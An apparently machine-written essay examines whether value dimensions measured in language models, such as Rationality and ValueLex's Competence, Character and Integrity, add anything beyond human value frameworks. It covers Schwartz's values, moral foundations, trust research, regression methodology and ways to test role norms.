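Hanel and colleagues ran this kind of test on models of human values. They gave seven value measures to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University, along with questionnaires on prosocial behavior, mental health and environmental behavior. They dropped four of the measures, mostly because their reliability was too low. The other three were Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, a survey by Valdiney Gouveia that covers six broad values, and a task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger.

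They used hierarchical regression, entering one set of scores and then testing whether adding another explained more of the variance. They tried every order of entry, with the 236 students who had complete data. The table shows the results for Schwartz's and Gouveia's values. The percentages are adjusted *R*², which corrects for the number of predictors.

| Outcome | Schwartz alone | Gouveia alone | Both | Gain from adding Gouveia | Gain from adding Schwartz |
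|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior | 14% | 6% | 15% | 1 point | 9 points |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | 17% | 1 point | 14 points |
| Environmental behavior | 23% | 8% | 24% | 1 point | 16 points |

All three gains from adding Schwartz's values were statistically significant, and none of the gains from adding Gouveia's were. Gouveia's values therefore added almost no predictive information beyond Schwartz's for these outcomes, although they predicted two of the three when entered alone. The "alone" columns show only that one set predicts better, so the table has to include both orders of entry.

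The point-division task alone explained 2 percent of the variance in environmental behavior. It added just under 1 percentage point to what Schwartz's values explained, which was not quite significant (*p* = .088). When Hanel and colleagues kept only the scores that correlated significantly with the outcome, the task's contribution became significant (*p* = .027), and so did that of Gouveia's measure for prosocial behavior. A small gain can thus depend on which predictors the researcher keeps, and choosing them by their correlations in the same data tends to favor those that did well there by chance.

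Hanel and colleagues also suggest that Schwartz's questionnaire may have an advantage because its items resemble the outcomes. One item is about caring for nature, and the value it measures best predicted environmental behavior. A Rationality scale would have the same unfair advantage if the outcome were an evaluator's rating of how logical an answer is.

A German study is even more relevant to the argument about Rationality, because it tests measures that correlate only weakly with Schwartz's values. *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012) compared his values with two other measures in the sample of 762 adults mentioned above. One was postmaterialism, a preference for goals such as free speech over economic and physical security. The other was self-expression values, a related scale that emphasizes personal autonomy and equality.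 Neither correlated above .4 with any Schwartz value.

Despite these similar correlations, self-expression values explained more beyond Schwartz's values than postmaterialism did. Postmaterialism raised the explained variance in xenophobia from 31 to 35 percent when added to background variables such as age and education, but only from 58.4 to 58.8 percent when Schwartz's values were already included. Adding self-expression values to Schwartz's values raised the explained variance from 35 to 42 percent for attitudes to sexual permissiveness and from 25 to 30 percent for attitudes to end-of-life decisions.

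Some of the second result may come from overlapping content, because the self-expression scale includes items on abortion, divorce and homosexuality, though removing the abortion item made little difference to the end-of-life result. But correlations below .4 clearly did not show which measure would add explanatory power. Postmaterialism could also have a large unexplained part that matters for outcomes Beckers and colleagues did not study.

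### The safety and alignment comparisons

Ye and colleagues also compared how well their dimensions and Schwartz's values predict models' scores on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. They measured each model's values from its answers to prompts from the benchmark, then trained a classifier to predict which of two models had the higher safety score.

| Value scores used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The five new dimensions | 87% ± 9 |
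| Schwartz's four higher-order groups | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten basic values | 74% ± 16 |

The new dimensions did best, but the test was very small. The procedure comes from the 2024 paper, in which Ye and colleagues divided 17 models into nine for training, four for choosing the best version of the classifier and four for testing. Four models form only six pairs, so getting one more pair right raises the score by 17 percentage points. The difference between 87 and 81 percent is about a third of a pair per test. Averaging over 30 random divisions helps a little, but they all use the same 17 models.

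Some of the pairs are also nearly tied. Ten of the 17 models have safety scores between 91 and 98 out of 100, and two of them differ by 0.01 points, so predicting which of those two is safer is mostly luck.

In principle, a set of scores that predicts better than another must contain information that the other lacks. Combining the two sets can't do worse than using the better one alone, provided that researchers know the right weights, but nine training models are too few to determine them. In the 2024 paper, Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include long-term orientation and individualism, predicted safety with 86 percent accuracy on their own. Adding Schwartz's ten values reduced this to 76 percent, because the classifier had to estimate ten more weights from the same few models.

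This probably also explains part of the poor result for Schwartz's ten values. His four higher-order groups are made up of the same values, so the ten should contain at least as much information as the four, but the ten scored seven points lower. The five new dimensions may have scored higher than the ten values partly because there are half as many of them.

Hofstede's 86 percent is also nearly identical to the new system's 87 percent. The figures come from separate papers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that predicting safety requires value dimensions that people lack.

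Replacing one set with the other also can't show which dimension is responsible for an improvement. The classifier gave Rationality a weight of .77, about the same as Social Responsibility and Rule-Following. But that classifier used only the five new dimensions, and Rationality's weight might be zero if Schwartz's universalism and security were included.

The alignment comparison has a similar design. Ye and colleagues trained a model to give answers whose value scores match a target profile, then scored its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, where higher is better for both.

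| Value system and evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, original evaluator | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz, ValueLlama | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| New dimensions, ValueLlama | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Changing the value system improved harmlessness by .14. Switching from the original setup to ValueLlama, along with a few other training changes, had already improved it by .12 while keeping Schwartz's values. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, so the .14 could be normal variation between training runs.

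The target profiles may also matter. Ye and colleagues derived them from data on which answers people prefer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the resulting Schwartz target was 1 for hedonism and 0 for achievement, whereas the earlier hand-written target was 0 for hedonism and 1 for achievement. Training a model to be as hedonistic as possible may make it easy to outperform.

Even a large, reliable advantage here would show only that the five dimensions are a convenient training target. A shorter or better-worded list of human values might have the same advantage. Neither comparison includes both sets of dimensions in one model, so neither measures what Rationality adds to Schwartz's values.

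### Testing the addition on held-out models

The missing test is a nested comparison between predictions from the human scores alone and predictions from those scores plus the new dimension. Researchers would choose the outcome in advance, estimate the weights on some models, and compare the two sets of predictions on other models. If Rationality adds information beyond the human scores, including it should reduce the errors on those other models. The reverse comparison, which adds the human scores to the new ones, would show what the new system leaves out.

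The outcome should come from different text than the value scores, preferably from behavior. In the safety comparison, the value scores and the safety scores both depend on how models respond to harmful requests, so a refusal can raise both Rule-Following and safety. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) measures values and behavior with separate questionnaires, covering areas such as charity and everyday conduct. This is better, but it still measures what a model reports about its behavior rather than what it does. For Rationality, a suitable outcome might be how often a model corrects a false claim when the user seems to want agreement.

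The human scores should include both Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, but that means using many predictors. *R*² rises with every added predictor, even a useless one, when it is calculated on the data used to fit the regression. If *k* predictors have no relation to the new score, *R*² will still average *k*/(*n* − 1) with *n* independent respondents. The table shows the *R*² expected from chance alone.

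| Human scores in the regression | 693 respondents | 33 respondents | 17 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four higher-order groups | 1% | 13% | 25% |
| Ten basic values | 1% | 31% | 63% |
| Ten basic values and six foundations | 2% | 50% | 100% |

For the data from Ye and colleagues, the column for 33 is more realistic. If the ten values explained 42 percent of the variance in Rationality, adjusted *R*² would be 41 percent with 693 independent respondents but 16 percent with 33. So having too few models makes a dimension look more reducible than it is, while error in the human scores makes it look less reducible, and the two effects need not cancel out.

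Testing more models would help most. Limiting the variance that 16 human scores would explain by chance to 5 percent takes about 320 independent models, which is hard to reach when many models are versions of one another. About 120 would be enough if the 16 scores were combined into Schwartz's four higher-order groups and the two broad groups of moral foundations. Combining them loses some detail, so a dimension that matches one narrow value could appear partly unexplained.

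Another option is ridge regression, which pulls all the weights toward zero unless the data strongly support them. It lets a researcher keep all 16 scores while fitting less noise. As a further check, the researcher can shuffle the new dimension's scores among the models and repeat the whole analysis many times to see how large an *R*² chance produces in that dataset.

Whatever the method, the held-out part should consist of whole model families and prompts, so that the regression can't succeed by recognizing either.

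Testing ordinary assistants without value-anchoring prompts avoids part of this difficulty but leaves less variation between models to explain. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models on realistic decisions based on Schwartz's ten values and found that their value profiles correlated at about 1.0, despite the models' different developers and training data. Researchers may learn more from models deliberately trained to differ, as long as the training does not target the values they want to compare.

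## Checking what is left over against other human constructs

If a regression on Schwartz's values and the moral foundations left half of the reliable variance in Rationality unexplained, Rationality would lie partly outside the two frameworks, but people might still have it. Psychologists have measured many human characteristics that neither framework includes, and a researcher has to compare the unexplained variance with those measures before calling it new.

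### Rationality as a moral standard and as a personal value

Some people think it is morally wrong to believe things without evidence. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) set out to measure this attitude in *Moralized Rationality*. They define moralized rationality as the view that relying on logic and evidence is a virtue and that relying on less rational methods, such as intuition or tradition, is a vice.

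They wrote 44 statements, half about the morality of being rational and half about how much the respondent personally values it. After testing these on two samples of Americans, they kept nine moral items, such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs", and six personal ones, such as "It is important to me personally to be a rational person". In a third sample, of 361 people, a model with two correlated factors fit fairly well (CFI .94, RMSEA .06), while a one-factor model did not (CFI .60, RMSEA .16). Scores on the moral scale were stable, correlating .77 with scores from the same people two to four months earlier.

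Five of their studies included the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and four of those also measured liberty, a proposed sixth foundation. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation for each foundation.

| Moral foundation | Moralized rationality | Personal importance of rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −.04 to .06 | .11 to .20 |
| Fairness | .05 to .19 | .21 to .36 |
| Loyalty | −.07 to .20 | −.25 to −.08 |
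| Authority | −.09 to .08 | −.28 to −.06 |
| Sanctity | −.14 to .09 | −.33 to −.17 |
| Liberty | −.04 to .03 | .14 to .21 |

In the largest study, with 574 people, the six squared correlations between moralized rationality and the moral foundations add up to 3 percent, and the scale's alpha was .90. So about 87 percent of the variance in people's scores was reliable and unrelated to the moral foundations. Moralized rationality would therefore count as a non-human value under the reasoning sometimes applied to language models, even though every respondent was human.

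The comparison did not include Schwartz's values, so moralized rationality might still overlap with those. Moralized rationality is also probably not the closest match for the Rationality dimension that Ye and colleagues found, because an assistant can give objective, evidence-based advice without condemning users who trust their horoscope. Ståhl and colleagues' personal scale is a better candidate, since it concerns a goal for oneself and not a standard for everyone. The personal and moralized scales correlated at only .23 to .42.

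People who value being rational, as measured by the personal scale, tend to care about fairness and to score low on authority and sanctity. In models, Rationality correlates .465 with universalism, which fits the link with fairness. But it also correlates slightly positively with security (.211) and conformity (.171), values that in people usually go with the binding foundations, which include authority and sanctity. This comparison is rough and indirect because the human and model correlations come from different respondents. A direct test would score the same models on Rationality and on the six personal items, preferably rewritten as situations, since most assistants would agree with all six as they stand.

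### The theoretical person

A much older human construct may fit even better. In 1921 the philosopher Eduard Spranger described six types of people, each with one dominant value orientation. The theoretical person seeks knowledge and truth, and the economic person seeks usefulness. Ten years later, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon turned the six types into a questionnaire.

Hanel and colleagues compared the types with Schwartz's list and found partial counterparts for four of them. Economic values overlap with achievement, for instance, and social values with benevolence. They judged the theoretical and aesthetic types more distinct, because Schwartz does not explicitly separate intellectual and artistic orientations from the rest. The theoretical type would cover the objectivity and logic in Rationality, as well as several words that ValueLex puts under Competence, including "accuracy",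 "factual" and "knowledge". This improves coverage, because "accuracy" is hard to place in either Schwartz's values or moral foundations.

However, this judgment rests on definitions alone. Hanel and colleagues dropped the Allport questionnaire for low reliability, so they could not test whether theoretical values predict anything that Schwartz's do not. Rokeach had also objected that it measures attitudes rather than ideals. Anyone who wants to compare Rationality with the theoretical type would first need to write better items.

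Schwartz's theory has some room for intellectual values. His older survey includes the item "intelligent", which a copy of the survey at dooy.info explains as "logical, thinking". In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), this item fell among the achievement values in 66 percent of 97 samples, a fairly weak link compared with 96 percent for "successful". Schwartz also matched a set of goals that other researchers had labeled "intellectual orientation" with a combination of self-direction and universalism.

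These two placements imply different correlations in models. If Rationality were the human wish to be intelligent, it should correlate with achievement, but Ye and colleagues report a correlation of .062. If it were an intellectual orientation, it should correlate with both universalism and self-direction. It correlates with universalism, but its correlation with self-direction is only .083. Neither placement fits well, which makes a separate theoretical value more plausible, at least as a hypothesis.

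### Competence, Character and Integrity as grounds for trust

The three ValueLex dimensions look much less unusual when compared with research on trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work and concluded that three perceived qualities explain most of why one party trusts another.

Ability is the set of skills that give someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People infer it from signs such as consistent behavior, a sense of justice, and a match between words and actions.

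Mayer and colleagues argue that the three qualities can vary independently. A potential mentor may be skilled and honest but have no attachment to an employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes to him. A later field study, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised employees' trust in top management, and that changes in how employees perceived the three qualities helped explain the rise.

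Research on how people perceive groups produced a similar set. *Group virtue* (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, 2007) found that positive traits formed separate factors for morality, competence and sociability. *Are we good (enough)?* (Leach, 2014) lists the moral traits as sincere, honest and trustworthy. Psychologists had earlier treated morality and sociability as one dimension, warmth. According to *Moral traits dominate group impression formation*, sociability is about cooperating and forming connections, while morality is about behaving correctly.

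Rokeach, whose list of values Schwartz built on, divided instrumental values (those about ways of behaving) more simply, into moral ones such as "honest" and competence ones such as "logical". He thought that people feel guilty when they violate moral values and ashamed of their inadequacy when they fall short on competence values.

| ValueLex dimension | Example words | Ground for trust | Dimension of group perception | Rokeach's division |
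|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | accuracy, efficiency, knowledge, wisdom | Ability | Competence | Competence |
| Character | kindness, empathy, patience, friendliness | Benevolence | Sociability | Moral |
| Integrity | fairness, transparency, accountability, justice | Integrity | Morality | Moral |

The match in the table is close, and it does not depend only on the labels GPT-4 chose. For example, one earlier study that Mayer and colleagues summarize lists ten conditions of trust. Besides competence and integrity, these include fairness, openness and discreetness, which correspond to "fairness", "transparency" and "confidentiality" under ValueLex's Integrity. Transparency and confidentiality have no obvious place in Schwartz's theory or the moral foundations.

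Labels can mislead when comparing dimensions. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle explained a speaker's credibility by intelligence, character and goodwill, a list similar to ValueLex's dimensions. By "character" he meant reliability and honesty, which belong with ValueLex's Integrity, while his "goodwill" belongs with ValueLex's Character.

Some ValueLex words fit poorly. "Cooperativeness" is under Competence but suggests sociability. "Patriotism", "environmentalism" and "freedom" are under Character but have little to do with being kind to a particular person. Schwartz's values cover these three better than the research on trust does.

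Rokeach's division is the weakest of the three comparisons. Schwartz calls past support for it minimal and suggests that this support may reflect the particular items Rokeach chose. Schwartz's own analyses gave no reason to separate instrumental values from other values. The division is still useful here because it shows that psychologists counted competence among human values long before language models existed.

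A more serious objection to all three comparisons is that trust and group perception concern how people judge others, whereas a value is a goal that a person holds. Someone may want a surgeon to be skilled above all without caring much about being skilled themselves. But this difference may explain the ValueLex results instead of counting against the match. A model that lists "accuracy" and "transparency" as its values may be listing the qualities that would make users trust it.

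The structure of the dimensions gives this idea some support. People who value honesty for themselves usually value helpfulness too, so Schwartz's survey groups the two, but when people judge others, they separate honesty from friendliness. ValueLex separates Integrity from Character, so it resembles how people judge others more than how they rank their own goals.

The models' priorities may differ from people's, but that would not make a dimension new. Participants in the research by Leach and colleagues said their group's morality mattered more to them than its competence. Biedma and colleagues, by contrast, found that models generally value Competence highly, although Baichuan leans toward Integrity.

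No study seems to have correlated the ValueLex dimensions with these human measures. A study could have people use a set of models for several weeks and rate each model's ability, benevolence and integrity. If the ValueLex scores measure grounds for trust, each score should predict its matching rating better than it predicts the other two. If Competence predicted all three ratings equally well, the match in the table would mostly reflect similar wording.

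### Honesty and responsibility

Much of integrity's apparent novelty comes from the choice of human questionnaire. Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire leaves out honesty, but his older survey of 56 values includes it, and the 1994 results show where it fits among people's other values.

| Survey item | Explanation in the survey | Basic value | Share of samples in that value's region | Share in a neighboring region |
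|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Working for the welfare of others | Benevolence | 98% | None reported |
| Honest | Genuine, sincere | Benevolence | 94% | 6% |
| Responsible | Dependable, reliable | Benevolence | 79% | 18% |
| Capable | Competent, effective, efficient | Achievement | 87% | None reported |

Honesty fell among the benevolence values or right next to them in all 97 samples, which came from 44 countries. So if Integrity is mainly honesty, a model's Integrity score should correlate with its benevolence score, and probably with its Character score. Comparing Integrity only with conformity, tradition and security, the values that Biedma and colleagues link to it, would not show these correlations.

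The survey's explanations also affect where the Competence words fit among human values. The explanation of "capable" includes "efficient", which strengthens the case for placing ValueLex's "efficiency" under achievement. The explanation of "responsible" includes "reliable", which ValueLex puts under Competence but which belongs with benevolence in people.

Moral foundations theory is less helpful because its original five foundations do not include honesty, and neither liberty nor the later split of fairness into equality and proportionality covers it. Honesty seems a reasonable candidate for another foundation, since the theory's founders left the list open, but neither version of their questionnaire has a scale for it.

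This omission reflects the questionnaire more than people's moral views. Ståhl and colleagues included "honest" among the nine traits of a moral person they took from an established measure of moral identity. Low correlations between Integrity and all the moral foundations would therefore be unsurprising, and the next comparison would be with honesty-humility, the sixth trait in the personality data that Westfall and Yarkoni analyzed.

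### The case for something new

The best argument for novelty rests on the words that still have no good human match. Explainability is the clearest example, because it refers to whether outsiders can work out how a system reached its output, and nobody describes a person as explainable, even though people can explain their decisions. User-orientation is another, since Schwartz's benevolence applies to people one is close to, and an assistant's users are strangers.

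On this view, it is a mistake to look for human counterparts word by word. An accountant values accuracy at work but also wants money, rest and the respect of colleagues. If a model has only the professional values, with no other wants competing with them, its values might be organized in a way that no person's are. That would also explain why the ValueLex dimensions do not seem to conflict.

But most of these words describe how to do a job, and professions have long had written standards for that. The international code of ethics for professional accountants has five fundamental principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behavior. In one example from Biedma and colleagues, the tuned model Tulu 2 listed its values as confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. Four of these five also appear in the accountants'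 code.

The norms of other professions cover much of the rest. Lawyers must serve clients they may not like, which is a fairly strict form of user-orientation. The professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery calls for technology to be as accessible as possible. Explainability has a partial counterpart, since judges give reasons for their rulings and doctors have to explain a treatment before a patient consents to it. The technical part of explainability, inspecting a system from outside, has no counterpart, but one technical word is a weak basis for a new dimension.

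Lieberman, whom Mayer and colleagues cite, argued in 1981 that trust in professionals depends on their competence and integrity. Two of the three ValueLex labels had thus already been applied to people whose job is to serve clients.

Biedma and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they write that models' values "reflect explicit human expectations". Their prompts may have encouraged this, since some ask about the model's "operational framework" or its "function and purpose".

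Professional codes show that people recognize the same standards, but not that those standards form the same dimensions. For example, accountants who care most about confidentiality might not be the ones who care most about objectivity. To test this, researchers could give the ValueLex prompts to several hundred professionals, asking half to answer as members of their profession and half as themselves. If the first group's answers yielded Competence, Character and Integrity and the second group's yielded something like Schwartz's circle, the professional role would explain most of what is distinctive about the ValueLex dimensions.

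### Separating a role norm from a value

A role norm is a standard that comes with a position. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, so a role norm that applies only while someone is on duty is not a value in his sense. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, makes a related distinction between the values an individual has internalized and a group's norms about what its members ought to do.

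A standard can move from one category to the other. Kates, writing on value orientations at the University of Oklahoma, describes how the expectations attached to a role can become part of someone's personality. The sign is intense guilt whenever the person breaks the rule. Researchers can't use guilt as a measure for language models, but they can check whether a standard still affects a model's behavior after the role that required it is removed.

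Two example completions in the ValueLex paper offer weak evidence, and they point in opposite directions. Tulu 2 completed a sentence beginning with "I" with a statement about liking to spend its free time reading books and learning new things, which sounds nothing like its list of professional principles. Baichuan, another tuned model, completed the same sentence with a statement about liking things to be done perfectly, down to the little details, which is very close to Competence. Each is a single completion, and another run might have produced something else.

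A proper test would measure the same behavior in several roles. For accuracy, the researcher could record the share of small factual errors that a model corrects without being asked when it is an assistant, a buyer negotiating a price, and a character in a story. The researcher would then check whether the models that correct more errors than others as assistants also do so in the other roles. Lower accuracy outside the assistant role would be expected, and would not by itself show that accuracy is only a role norm.

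Suppose three models correct 90, 80 and 70 percent of the errors as assistants, and 30, 20 and 10 percent as characters in a story. The role has a large effect, but the models keep their order and the gaps between them, so some difference between them does not depend on the role. If all three corrected 20 percent of the errors in the story, the models would differ only as assistants.

With more models, the researcher can correlate scores between two roles and compare that correlation with the one between two sets of tasks in the same role. If models' accuracy correlates .80 between two sets of assistant tasks and .75 between assistant tasks and negotiations, nearly all of the stable differences between models carry over to negotiations. If the correlation between assistant tasks and negotiations is .10, accuracy is mostly a norm of the assistant role.

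Role-playing makes a low conscientiousness score hard to interpret, because a model that plays a careless character well may be following its instructions conscientiously. It is therefore better to change the situation than to give the model a personality. The negotiation does this, because nobody tells the buyer to be careless. Another option is to leave the model in its usual role but have the operator, the company deploying it, say that speed matters more than accuracy and that no one will check the figures. If the model still mentions a serious error, it is giving accuracy more weight than the operator asked for, although its developer may have trained it to do so in every role.

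A standard that a model learns in training can still be a value, just as one that a person learns from their upbringing can. Schwartz lists socialization among the ways people acquire values. A model's concern for accuracy could have started as a developer's description of the model's job and still hold across every situation researchers try. It would then count as a value by Schwartz's definition, and should be compared with the theoretical person's striving for truth.
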